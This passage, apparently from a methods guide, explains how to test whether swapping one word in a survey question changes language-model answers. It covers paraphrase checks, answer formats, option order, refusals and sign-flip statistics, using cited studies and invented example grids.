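Here the gap nearly disappears once both versions describe the same policy, so the word had mostly affected answers by changing what policy the question seemed to describe. If the gap had stayed at four points, tone would be the better explanation. If it had dropped to two, content and tone would probably both have played a part.

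The last row of the table checks for a simpler explanation, that a single word may have less influence in a longer prompt, whatever the extra text contains. The tester can use a passage of equal length that gives no details of the rule, such as one about how many beds the hospital has and when it opened. If the gap also shrank after that passage, the details of the rule would not be the reason.

A change in overall support can also shrink the gap, since an effect that moves support by four points near 50% moves it by only about two at 85%. The tester should therefore compare gaps in log-odds before concluding that one has closed.

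If the gap does close, adding the details one at a time can show which of them the word had implied. The penalty is the obvious detail to start with. Testing "mandate" and "requirement" both with and without it would show whether "mandate" still lowers support when everyone knows that people who refuse will lose their jobs, which the Economist/YouGov poll could not show.

How much the distinction matters depends on who will use the results. A pollster whose questionnaire contains only the short question needs to know the whole gap, whatever causes it. A hospital drafting an announcement will state the deadline, exemptions and penalty anyway, so the spelled-out condition is closer to what its staff will read.

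### Checking that the variants are equivalent

The frames in the grid should match in both meaning and tone, because they serve as ordinary rewordings of one another. The candidate terms should match in meaning as closely as possible but can differ in tone, since that is the difference being tested.

Software can do part of the checking. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied whether models answer factual and mathematical questions consistently when the wording changes. They put each machine-written paraphrase through three filters. The first discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. In the second, a language model judged whether both questions asked for exactly the same information. The third tested for mutual entailment, using a model trained to estimate whether one text implies another, and required a score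 of at least 0.75 in both directions.

Testing entailment in both directions exposes added or dropped details. "I support a vaccination mandate for hospital staff" implies "I support a vaccination mandate for hospital nurses", but not the reverse, so a frame that mentioned only nurses should fail. Entailment holds between statements, so it makes sense to turn the survey questions into statements like these before checking them.

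For a wording test, the tester should either relax the word-overlap filter's limit or skip the filter, because it would reject every minimal pair. "Do you support or oppose a vaccination mandate for hospital staff?" has 11 words, and the "requirement" version shares 10 of them, or 91%. Short survey questions leave so little room for variety that the filter would reject even frame 2, which shares nine of the 11 words with frame 1.

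Human raters agreed with the filtering result in 92% to 98% of roughly 1,250 pairs, depending on the set of questions. That is reassuring, but Faghih and colleagues used questions that have a correct answer. Two versions of an arithmetic problem are equivalent if they lead to the same number, but two versions of an opinion question can describe the same policy and still make it sound more or less attractive. An entailment model isn't designed to detect that difference.

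The tester therefore needs to ask raters both whether two frames mean the same thing and which one makes the rule sound better. If the raters split about evenly on the second question, the frames probably share a tone. If most of them pick the same frame, the tester should list it among the things to test, not among the neutral rewordings. The raters should see a blank or a plain word such as "rule" in place of the candidate term, so that they judge only the frame.

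The result also depends on who rates the paraphrases. Two of the researchers in Moore's study reviewed all 657 English paraphrases on controversial topics and removed only three. For the other languages, they recruited raters, showed them all the paraphrases of one question and asked whether every one asked the same thing. The raters agreed that they did for 389 of 562 sets, or 69%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a single odd paraphrase fails a whole set and the languages differ. Still, people reviewing their own data set may be too generous.

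The English review was also uneven. It rightly removed a case with a subtle difference between asking whether offering a route to citizenship is "the government's responsibility" and asking whether the government "should" provide one. But it kept the contrast between "necessary" and "should" in the transgender coverage set, which is about as large, along with the change in who makes the rule. A reviewer reading hundreds of sentences for general similarity will miss differences that a short checklist would catch: who acts, who is affected, how strong the obligation is, and what happens to people who don't comply.

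Automatic filters are least reliable for the kinds of rewording that a wording test most needs them to check. Chataigner and colleagues had people rate 4,452 machine-written paraphrases and compared the ratings with the results of automatic filters. Of the paraphrases that the filters accepted, people approved 89% of those that changed a preposition, 67% of those that used synonyms, and only 43% of those that switched between active and passive voice. Software may accept a frame that turns "Do you support" into "Is a mandate supported by you", even though a reader would reject it. Reading every question aloud takes only a few minutes with eight frames, or even 20, so there is no reason to rely on filters alone.

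### Showing the answer options to the paraphrasing model

A language model can also misinterpret a question when paraphrasing it. This happened in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, October 2026), which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol to write many rewordings of Pew survey questions as training material. Some survey questions are incomplete without their answer options, such as "Please choose the statement that comes closer to your own views", where the topic appears only in the statements.

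For one such question, GPT-5.6-Sol received only the opening, misread the topic and produced five paraphrases that couldn't be answered with the original options. After Liu and colleagues added the options to the prompt, all five paraphrases worked. This is one example and doesn't establish an error rate, but adding the options is easy. The researchers instructed the model to rewrite only the question and keep the options as its natural answers. A second model then checked whether the options still made sense as answers. For four questions, too few paraphrases passed, so the researchers wrote the missing ones by hand.

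The hospital question names its own options, so a paraphrasing model is unlikely to misunderstand it completely, but it can still write a version that doesn't fit the options. If they ran from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose" and the model had not seen them, it might write "Would you vote for a vaccination mandate for hospital staff?", which calls for a yes or a no.

The same study shows that a high similarity score doesn't guarantee natural wording. Liu and colleagues also replaced individual words with synonyms and kept the results that scored at least 0.80 out of 1 for similarity to the source. One result asked people to "elect the statement" that reflected their views, and another referred to their "particular standpoints". Both are close to the original in meaning, but a pollster wouldn't use either. Such odd phrasing may do little harm in training material, but in a wording test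 it could shift the answers more than "mandate" does.

### Fixing the frames before seeing any answers

Even with careful checks, a tester can still choose frames that suit the prediction. Someone who expects "mandate" to lower support may unintentionally write sentences in which it sounds especially harsh. One safeguard is to have two people write frames separately and to finalize the list before the model answers any questions.

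Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, used this procedure in November to study how language models respond to a user who insists on a false answer. The model answered a factual question, the user contradicted it, and the researchers recorded how often the model accepted the false answer. To find out how much the results depended on their standard wording of the contradiction, two of the researchers independently wrote six alternatives each, and the team fixed all 12 before collecting any responses. They then tested every wording on the same 100 questions with three models, counting only questions that the model had first answered correctly.

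On average, the three models gave in less often with the new wordings than with the standard one, by 13, 22 and 29 percentage points. Each author's wordings lowered the average rate in every model, so the drop did not depend on one person's style. Individual wordings varied widely. For Qwen 3.5 4B, they ranged from 22 points below the standard wording to 8 points above it. Using only the standard wording would have made these models look more easily swayed than they usually are.

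These prompts tried to talk a model out of a fact and were not survey questions, so the effect sizes are little guide to "mandate" and "requirement". The procedure still carries over well. Dutta and colleagues sampled wordings, which a researcher has to do to learn whether a result holds under rewording, because testing one sentence on another thousand topics only gives more information about that sentence.

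For the hospital question, two people could each write four or more frames around a blank, without seeing each other's work and ideally without knowing which words will fill it. The tester can then compare the word gap between the two sets. If one person had written the odd-numbered rows of the invented grid and the other the even-numbered rows, the average gaps would be 5.5 and 2.5 points. Both gaps favour "requirement", but the size of the effect remains uncertain. If the two sets had favoured different words, the result would have depended on who wrote the questions.

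Freezing the list matters most for frames that go against the pattern. Row 6 in the grid is the only one in which "mandate" wins, and it is also the longest and clumsiest. A tester who sees the results first could easily decide that it isn't a proper equivalent and delete it. Without it, the average gap rises from 4.0 to 4.7 points, and "requirement" wins in all seven remaining frames. If the word had no effect, the probability of a result this strong would be 0.8%, against 3.5% for the full grid, so one deletion would make the evidence look more than four times as strong. Vardi and Sedoc say of their own tests that whether a variation is reasonable must not depend on whether the recommendation survives it. If row 6 is too clumsy to use, the tester has to remove it before the first call to the model.

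## Putting the question to the model

After fixing the frames, the tester has to decide whether the model will choose an option or write freely, whether it will reason first, and what temperature to use. Using the same settings for both words keeps most of these choices from creating a false difference between the words. The settings can still hide a real difference, for instance by pushing nearly every answer to the same option. Refusals and unusable answers can create a false difference even when the settings match, because one word may lead to more of them than the other.

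### Forced choice or free text

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, how much the answer format matters. They gave ten language models the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Each proposition has four answer options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral one. The answers determine a position on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian).

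When the prompt listed the options without requiring a choice, every model often failed to pick one. The most compliant, a Mistral model, gave valid answers to 76% of the propositions, while three of the four GPT models gave none. Of 100 invalid answers the researchers read, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides. With an added instruction to pick an option, GPT-3.5 complied at least 80% of the time, but GPT-4 still gave few or no valid answers.

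Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model to write freely about each proposition, for example in a blog post, and to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text on 19 of the 62 propositions, and the Mistral model did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition, so the format probably biased the answers.

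Changing only the opening phrase also moved the results. When the prompt asked how GPT-3.5 "perceives" the propositions, the model scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social one, where negative numbers mean left and libertarian. When the prompt told it to "state" its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. These two results are farther apart than the test's website placed Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Across ten such phrasings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 propositions, and since the temperature was zero, random variation explains little of this. In the hospital grid, the opening phrase is part of the frame, so the "mandate" and "requirement" versions always share it.

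Forced choice suits a pollster because human respondents would see the same options. Free text suits an evaluator better because it is closer to what ordinary users read, but a second model usually has to classify the answers. In Röttger's study, GPT-4's classifications matched human labels on at least 99% of a 200-answer sample. In a wording test, the classifier may itself react to "mandate", but replacing both tested words with "rule" before classification avoids this.

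Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight ways of forcing a closed answer, using 32 million simulated responses from ten models. They showed the options in four versions, in original or reversed order and either written out or marked with an index such as A, B and C. The table shows how closely a simulated respondent's answers agreed across the four versions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Model size is in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

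| How the researcher gets the answer | Models of 7–8 billion | Models of 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the probabilities of the first token | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Lets the model output only a listed option | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Asks for reasoning, then a listed option | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Asks for a probability for each option | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Lets the model write freely, then classifies the text | 0.54 | 0.76 |

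Ahnert and colleagues advise against using first-token probabilities, even though they need only one call to the model. Limiting the output to the listed options did nearly as well as free text with much less compute, and it came closest to individual people's answers on most of the surveys.

Restricting the model to a fixed set of answers has a serious drawback for a wording test, because the model can't refuse. If it would have refused more often under "mandate", those refusals become "Support" or "Oppose" answers and the tester never learns of them. It is safer to ask for a one-word answer in the prompt, record every response, and use the restricted version as a check.

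### Order, labels and number of options

*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) presents free software for putting questionnaires to language models, which the group evaluated on more than 40 million simulated answers. The software can reverse the answer options automatically, which is useful because the group had earlier found that models favour whichever option comes last. The tester should use both orders equally often for each word. In the hospital question, that means reversing the phrase "support or oppose" as well as the options in the final instruction, because both set an order.

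A model's strong preference for one position can hide the effect of a word, even when the option orders are balanced. Suppose a model answers "Support" 95% of the time when that option comes last and 5% of the time when it comes first. The average is 50%, which looks like evenly divided opinion. But a word that would add five points if the model answered "Support" 50% of the time in both orders adds only about one point here, because the answers in each order are nearly fixed. Reporting the two orders separately would expose the problem.

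The order of the answer options may even change the direction of a difference between groups. In *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026) had models answer a loneliness survey as younger and older Europeans. In a small check for France, reversing the options changed which age group GPT-5.6 Terra presented as lonelier. With only six answers per group in each order, the change could be due to chance, but the check is easy to repeat on a larger scale.

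Labels such as A and B, or 1 and 2, can also affect a model's answer. In *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026) presented 1,235 opinion questions, each with five reworded answer scales and six option orders, in four label formats. They tested eight models, each in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. Some base models reversed their position on the same question when the scale changed. Instruction tuning cut the variation by about half. With the options in random order, the tuned models were more consistent without labels, which supports asking for the word "Support" or "Oppose" rather than a letter.

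A question with two answer options is the simplest choice, but it would miss a shift from "strongly support" to "somewhat support" caused by the word "mandate". A five-point scale could detect that shift, though models' answers on such scales tend to vary little. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, a 2026 study of moral judgements about healthcare, used scales of five or seven points. The typical model configuration gave its most common answer in 63% to 84% of trials, depending on the question.

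An odd number of points also adds a middle option. Kreutner and colleagues report that six of nine models chose the middle significantly more often when a five-point scale offered one, and eight of nine did so with 11 points. Changing a word could therefore shift answers from "Support" to the middle without raising "Oppose". For the hospital question, a two-option version works well as the main test, with a five-point version as a supplement. The tester should report the share of every option and never compare "mandate" on one scale with "requirement" on another.

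### The order of facts in the persona

Reordering the facts in a persona can change the model's answers. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 30 policy questions as each of 200 real respondents to a large American election survey. They repeated this 100 times, shuffling the order of the demographic and ideological details without changing the wording.

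Across 100 runs, the gap between the lowest and highest overall support was 6 to 20 percentage points, depending on the issue, and at least ten points on 13 of the 30 issues. Support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. But the standard deviation was about two points on a typical issue, so two orders picked at random would usually differ by around three points, and some of that may be random variation between repeats. GPT-3.5 is also an old model. Even so, a three-point difference is about three-quarters of the four-point gap between wordings in the hospital grid.

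A fixed order avoids this variation but ties the result to that order. Suchecki and Florès always put personal values last, directly before the question, and acknowledge that their results may partly reflect this. In a wording test, a fixed order would leave the gap between the two words unaffected only if it shifted the answers to both equally. "Mandate" might matter less when "votes Republican" comes right before the question, for example, because the party would then determine the answer.

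For each persona and frame, the program draws one random order, uses it for both the "mandate" and "requirement" prompts, and then draws a new order for the next pair. Drawing separate orders for the two words would also be fair on average, but it would add noise to every comparison. Shuffling only once per run would be a mistake because the "mandate" and "requirement" runs would then differ in order as well as wording.

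### Reasoning, temperature and repeats

Reasoning before the answer could weaken or strengthen the effect of a word. A model might write that a mandate is a requirement and treat the two alike, or the word "mandate" might lead it to write more about coercion. Ahnert and colleagues found that reasoning did not consistently bring simulated answers closer to people's and sometimes made them worse, so there is little reason to add it for accuracy. But a firm whose product uses a reasoning model should test that model with reasoning on.

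The same reasoning setting can produce different amounts of reasoning in different models. Kumagae and Kaneko found that at the "minimal" setting, Gemini Pro still used about 260 reasoning tokens per call, while Gemini Flash-Lite used none. When they turned reasoning up on GPT-5.4-nano, they raised the output limit to 16,384 tokens to leave room for it. With a low limit, a model can run out of tokens before it answers, so if "mandate" leads to longer reasoning than "requirement", more of its answers will be missing.

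The evidence on temperature is mixed. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) reports that results from GPT, Gemini and Grok models barely changed between temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) found that at low temperatures, model answers clustered on a few points of the scale more than human answers did, and that raising the temperature step by step from 0.4 to 1.2 brought the spread closer to the human one. Some services ignore the temperature setting, which may also explain stable results.

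High temperatures cause a clearer problem. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), open models at a temperature of 1.5 broke the required format so often that the researchers had to skip more than 70% of the responses. At 2.0, one model produced gibberish. A temperature of 1, or the vendor's default, is a sensible choice for a wording test.

The number of repeats needed depends on how much the answers vary, which a pilot can measure. Li and colleagues ran 540 trial calls before settling on 50 for each combination of model, country, introduction and condition, and they excluded the trial answers from the main results. Repeats matter most when the prompts don't include personas. If they do, the best split of calls between frames, personas and repeats depends on which adds the most variation.

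### Separate conversations and recorded versions

One reason not to ask every question in a separate conversation is the extra computation. Kreutner and colleagues put 16 questions about social groups to models posing as 7,530 real survey participants. Asking all 16 in one prompt used 723 input tokens per persona, compared with 4,288 in separate conversations, and took less than half the computing time. For Llama 3.3 70B, the single prompt also matched the answers of demographic groups about 8% better. The researchers therefore recommend it as a default for surveys with long personas.

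A wording test still needs a fresh conversation for each version, because earlier context can change the answers. In the same study, Llama 3.3 70B's ratings of gay and lesbian people moved clearly towards the middle of the scale when its context included the earlier questions and answers. If a real questionnaire would place other questions before the hospital question, the tester can include them, as long as they are the same in both versions.

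The tester should also alternate between the two words from call to call. If all the "mandate" prompts run on Monday and all the "requirement" prompts on Tuesday, an overnight update to the model would look like an effect of the wording. Li and colleagues mixed their conditions throughout each model's run, which spreads any such change across all the conditions.

The model's name alone doesn't identify what the tester measured, because versions with the same name can behave differently. Röttger's team recorded dated versions, and the newer of their two GPT-4 versions resisted forced choice even more than the older one. Even with a good record, it may become impossible to repeat a test exactly. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March 2026, so the physics-education study *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) had to use its successor for a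 replication. Li's team found that some services reveal no dated version. In that case, the tester should save the model's name, the dates of the calls, the settings, the full prompts and every raw answer.

### How invalid answers imitate a word effect

A rewording can make a model ignore the answer format. In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) tested five small models on 150 prompts, each reworded in five ways. When the original prompt asked for a bare label or a single choice, about 78% of the answers to the reworded versions fell outside the permitted options, often because the model replied in conversational prose. This happened even at temperature zero. Larger models may do better, but the tester should count invalid answers for every frame and word.

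Refusals do little harm if they are rare or equally common under both words and on both sides of the question. But suppose that, without refusals, a model would give 530 "Support" and 470 "Oppose" answers in 1,000 calls with either word. With "mandate", it refuses in 100 of the cases where it would have answered "Support" and five of those where it would have answered "Oppose". With "requirement", the corresponding figures are 11 and nine.

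| | "Mandate" | "Requirement" |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| "Support" | 430 | 519 |
| "Oppose" | 465 | 461 |
| Refused or invalid | 105 | 20 |
| Support among valid answers | 48.0% | 53.0% |

After the tester discards the refusals, support appears five points higher with "requirement" than with "mandate", even though the wording changed only whether the model answered. The 85 extra refusals are a real effect of "mandate" and worth reporting, but they are not opposition to the rule. Discarding refusals could also hide a real drop in support if "mandate" caused one but also led the model to refuse in cases where it would otherwise have opposed the rule.

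The tester doesn't know what the missing answers would have been, but can calculate the extremes. Counting all 105 missing "mandate" answers as "Oppose" gives 43.0% support, and counting them all as "Support" gives 53.5%. For "requirement" the limits are 51.9% and 53.9%. Support under "requirement" could therefore be anywhere from 1.6 points lower to 10.9 points higher than under "mandate". If each word had only ten missing answers, the gap would be uncertain by one point in either direction.

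Refusal rates can differ sharply between versions of a prompt. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked models how they would feel about situations such as renting a room to someone with a mental illness. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans but only 20 of 60 matching prompts about Americans. Discarding refusals before measuring bias hides this difference. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the main result, and a wording test should likewise report the rate for each word. They also suggest a separate category for answers that open with a disclaimer about being an AI and then choose an option.

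In the loneliness study, the share of invalid answers depended on both the wording and the persona. Overall, 99% of the answers were valid, but the figure fell to 85% when DeepSeek V4 Flash posed as older adults under one of three introductions. Several of the rejected answers contained low loneliness scores, so discarding them may have made older people look lonelier. Li's team had decided beforehand not to calculate a margin of error from fewer than 45 valid answers out of 50, and they kept to that rule. A tester can set a similar minimum for every combination of word and frame.

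Repeating a question until the model gives a valid answer replaces its refusals with answers it gave only after repeated prompting. Retries are fine after a technical failure, such as a lost connection, but refusals should stay in the record.

The program that sorts the answers needs checking too. If it looks only for the word "support", it will count "I can't support or oppose this" as "Support". In a second set of prompts, Kashif's team found that a filter searching for "can't" with a straight apostrophe missed 20 refusals written with a curly one, all of them about North Koreans. Without those refusals, Llama 3.1 seemed to refuse prompts about North Koreans 1.15 times as often as prompts about Americans, when the true figure was 1.76. Reading a few dozen raw answers for each wording would catch most such errors.

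## Calculating the word's effect and its uncertainty

The main result of a wording test is the average gap between the two words. In each frame, the tester subtracts the share of "Support" answers under "mandate" from the share under "requirement", then averages these gaps over all the frames. With M frames:

> word effect = (gap in frame 1 + gap in frame 2 + ... + gap in frame M) / M

The eight gaps in the hospital grid average +4.0 points, where a positive gap means that "requirement" drew more support than "mandate". Gaps that favor "mandate", such as the one in row 6, count as negative and lower the average. Every frame gets the same weight, even if refusals left some with fewer valid answers.

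The tester can also average the gaps in log-odds, which gives 0.16 for the grid. Log-odds are better for comparing models whose overall support differs widely, but they can't be used when a frame scores exactly 0% or 100%, because they are then infinite. Percentage points are easier to read and work well when support is near 50%.

### Measures that show movement but not direction

Many studies of prompt sensitivity report how much answers changed but not in which direction. The simplest such measure is the share of answers that flipped. Suppose 1,000 personas answer both versions of the question, 120 switch from "Oppose" to "Support" and 70 switch the other way. The flip share is 19%, and the word effect, which is the net change in support, is five percentage points. If 95 had switched each way, the flip share would still be 19%, but the effect would be zero.

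Faghih and colleagues use a related measure, the mismatch rate, which is the share of questions on which a model's answer to the original wording differs from its most common answer across all the wordings. For GPT-3.5 on one set of factual questions, the mismatch rate was 21.8%, but accuracy differed by only 2.3 points between the original-wording answers and the most common answers. Accuracy doesn't reflect changes that cancel out or switches between a wrong answer and no answer, but the mismatch rate counts both.

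Flip shares also include random variation. A persona that supports the rule half the time will give different answers in half of all pairs of runs, even if the wording never changes. Faghih and colleagues avoided this by making the models answer deterministically. A tester who can't do that should measure how often answers flip between repeats of the same prompt and compare that rate with the flip rate between wordings.

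Other measures compare whole answer distributions. In these formulas, p and q are an option's shares under the two words, m is the average of p and q, and Σ means adding up over all the options:

> total variation = ½ Σ |p − q|
>
> Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p, q) = Σ p × log₂(p / q)
>
> Jensen–Shannon divergence = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how poorly one distribution approximates the other. Its value usually changes if p and q are swapped, and it becomes infinite if an option appears under the first word but never under the second, which happens easily with few repeats. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

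None of the three measures shows the direction of a change. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between 48% and 53% support is 0.0018 bits, whether support rose or fell. If a word added five percentage points in four frames and removed five in the other four, the average divergence would look the same as for a word that added five points in all eight.

Jensen–Shannon divergence is also biased upwards in small samples. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the standard result that the entropy of n sampled answers falls short of the true entropy by about (r − 1)/2n, where r is the number of options. Since Jensen–Shannon divergence is a difference between entropies, two sets of n answers to exactly the same question will show an average divergence of about (r − 1)/4n. With two options and 200 answers per set, this is 0.0018 bits, as much as a real five-point shift would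 produce.

Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, reworded survey questions to see whether simulated respondents would give fewer socially approved answers. Divergence from human answers has no direction and could have fallen for other reasons, so they added a signed measure of how far the model leaned towards the approved option. They counted a rewording as a success only if answers to the original question had leaned that way and both measures fell.

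Divergences are still useful when a question has more than two options. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares the answers models give alone and in a group. It reports both the divergence and a signed shift towards one option, and lists the cases where total variation differs from the size of that shift by more than 0.02. In those cases, answers also moved among the other options. For the hospital question, a similar mismatch could show that "mandate" had moved answers from "Support" to a middle option.

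### Why 500 personas are not 500 independent answers

If 500 personas answer every question, it is tempting to analyse the result like a poll of 500 people. Helm and Priebe's model explains why this goes wrong. In symbols, the line given earlier reads:

> logit(pᵢⱼ) = bᵢ + w + uⱼ + vᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that persona i answers "Support" to phrasing j, and the logit is its log-odds. The persona's baseline is bᵢ, and w is the word effect, which applies to only one of the two words. The phrasing shifts every persona equally by uⱼ, and vᵢⱼ is a shift specific to persona i and phrasing j.

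The shared shift is the problem, because adding personas doesn't average it out. Helm and Priebe use ρ for the proportion of the variance caused by phrasing that is shared across personas. Their estimates ranged from 0.09 to 0.48 across nine models. They couldn't estimate ρ for a tenth model because it always answered "Yes". For the smallest Mistral model, the estimates imply that a typical shared shift would raise a persona's chance of answering "Yes" from 50% to about 67%.

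The value of ρ limits how much the personas can help. N personas average out the shift from one phrasing only as well as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent personas would. When ρ is 0.4, 50 personas are equivalent to about 2.4 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that above 2.5.

Helm and Priebe tested the sign test, which checks which of two messages each persona preferred and treats the personas as independent. In their comparison of sneakers with sneakers, a correct test would have found a difference in about 5% of runs. With 50 personas, the sign test found one in 31% to 72% of runs for the nine models whose answers varied. Their own permutation test, which uses the phrasing as the unit, found one in 2% to 8%. With ten personas, the sign test found one in 0% to 32%, which confirms that the larger sample made false positives more common.

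The hospital grid removes part of this problem because shifts that affect both words equally cancel out. But the word's effect may still vary between frames. If mentioning both camps weakens the effect of "mandate" in row 6, it probably does so for most personas, so counting each persona separately would again overstate the evidence.

Psychologists encountered the same error long before language models. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) recounts a thought experiment that Herbert Clark made famous in 1973 and applies its point to claims about GPT-4. Two experimenters compare nouns with verbs, each using their own small selection of words. Both get statistically significant results, but in opposite directions. Each result holds for the words chosen, but the experimenters wrongly extend it to all nouns and verbs. A tester who uses only one frame makes the same mistake by extending the result to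 other sentences.

Suppose the true word effect varies between frames with a standard deviation of four points. With M frames, this variation alone gives the average effect a standard error of 4/√M points, or four points with one frame and one point with sixteen. The next table shows what happens if the tester uses one frame and calculates the margin of error as for an ordinary poll, with support near 50%.

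| Answers per word | Calculated 95% margin (points) | Typical real error (points) | Share of intervals containing the true average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±9.8 | 6.4 | 87% |
| 2,000 | ±3.1 | 4.3 | 53% |
| 20,000 | ±1.0 | 4.0 | 19% |

More data narrows the interval without correcting the error in the estimate. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found this in real data from language models judging which of two chatbot replies was better. With 100 comparisons, 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt were reasonably accurate, but with 2,000, only 78% of them contained the average over all the judges and prompts.

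With enough repeats, even a trivial edit can produce a significant result. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) shows this by writing Fisher's initials with and without dots. The difference in the answers was real but had no practical importance. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore advises basing sample size on the number of independent units, such as distinct prompts. In a wording test, those units are the frames.

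### The sign-flip test

A sign-flip test uses one number per frame, regardless of how many personas and repeats went into it. In an invented example, the tester gives the eight hospital frames to a second model and gets gaps of +6, +4, +9, −1, +5, +7, +2 and +8 points, which average 5.0.

If the choice of word made no difference, each gap would be as likely to favour "mandate" as "requirement", so the +6 could just as easily have been −6. The test therefore keeps the sizes of the gaps, tries every combination of plus and minus signs, and counts how many combinations give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one.

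Eight gaps have 2⁸ = 256 combinations of signs. The average is 5.25 when all eight are positive and 5.0, the observed value, when only the gap of 1 is negative. The next largest average is 4.75, when only the gap of 2 is negative. Counting the mirror images at −5.25 and −5.0, four combinations are at least as extreme as the observed result. The p-value is therefore 4/256, or 0.016, so a word with no effect would produce a result this extreme about once in 64 tests.

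The original grid also gives a p-value of 0.016, although its average gap is only 4.0, because there too the one negative gap is the smallest. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect, so the tester should always report it with the average gap. For the placebo swap of "staff" and "employees", 188 of the 256 combinations are at least as extreme as the observed average of 0.5, which gives a p-value of 0.73.

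The sign-flip test uses more information than counting how many frames favour each word. If the reversed gap in the second model had been −9 and the +9 had been +1, seven of the eight frames would still have favoured "requirement", but the average gap would have dropped to 3.0 and the p-value would have risen to 0.18. A tester who wrote down the expected direction beforehand can count only the combinations on that side, which halves the p-value for the real data to 0.008.

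The test assumes that if the word had no effect, the gaps would be distributed symmetrically around zero. *Randomization Inference* (2024) sets out the theory for cases where this holds only approximately, as is usual with averages of many answers. The frames also have to be separate attempts at the question. The test could still be calculated from eight sentences that differ only in a comma, but they would provide little more evidence than one.

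*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how narrow training can cause wider misbehaviour in a model, follows the same principle. Its main comparisons use 50 answers to each of eight questions. It treats the prompt as the unit of evidence, however, and tests significance with permutations or sign flips.

The same eight gaps also give a margin of error. Their standard deviation is 3.3 points, and dividing by √8 gives a standard error of 1.2. With eight frames, the usual t-distribution multiplier is 2.36, so the 95% interval runs from 2.2 to 7.8 points. The result supports an effect in favour of "requirement", but the interval is too wide to tell whether the effect is three points or seven.

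### The smallest possible p-value

With M frames, the smallest p-value a two-sided sign-flip test can give is 2/2ᴹ. It occurs when every gap has the same sign, because only the observed signs and their exact reverse are then as extreme. With five frames the minimum is 2/32, or 0.0625, so the test can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold even if the word adds 30 points in every frame. Six frames can reach 0.031, and eight can reach 0.008. Predicting the direction allows a one-sided test, which halves these minimums, so five frames can reach 0.031.

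Two details of Helm and Priebe's paper don't fit this arithmetic. With one phrasing per message (M = 1), their printed algorithm always gives a p-value of 1, because reversing the sign of a single difference doesn't change its size, so the paper's Theorem 3 fails for that algorithm in this case. The paper also reports that with five phrasings per message, the permutation test detected a difference between sneakers and boots in up to 67% of runs, but a two-sided sign-flip test with five pairs cannot do so at the 5% level.

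This may be because the software shuffled all ten phrasings between the two messages. That can be done in 252 ways, so the p-value could fall to 0.008. Either way, the reported false alarm rates support treating the phrasing as the unit of analysis. A tester who plans to flip signs should disregard the power figures for five phrasings and use at least six frames, or eight to allow for one reversal.

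With 20 frames there are more than a million combinations, so software usually tries a random selection. If it draws w combinations and b of them are at least as extreme as the real result, the p-value is (b + 1)/(w + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves this formula and gives the conditions for it. For example, 120 extreme results among 9,999 draws give 121/10,000, or about 0.012. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that many programs leave out the added 1s and can report a p-value of exactly zero, which would pass any correction for testing many words.

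### Dividing a budget of calls

A tester with a fixed number of calls has to divide them between frames, personas and repeats. Each source of error shrinks only when the tester averages over more of whatever causes it. Leaving out smaller interactions, the error in the average gap is:

> error² = F²/M + P²/N + A²/(M × N × R)

There are M frames, N personas and R repeats. F is the standard deviation of the word effect across frames, P is its standard deviation across personas, and A is the random variation in the gap between one pair of answers. Messing uses a longer version of this formula for AI evaluations in general, adding terms for the choice of model and temperature.

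The table shows five ways to divide 4,000 calls, with one repeat each. Its assumed values are 4 points for F, 10 for P and about 71 for A, which is what A would be if every answer were as random as a coin toss.

| Frames | Personas | Error from frames | Error from personas | Error from random answers | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 500 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
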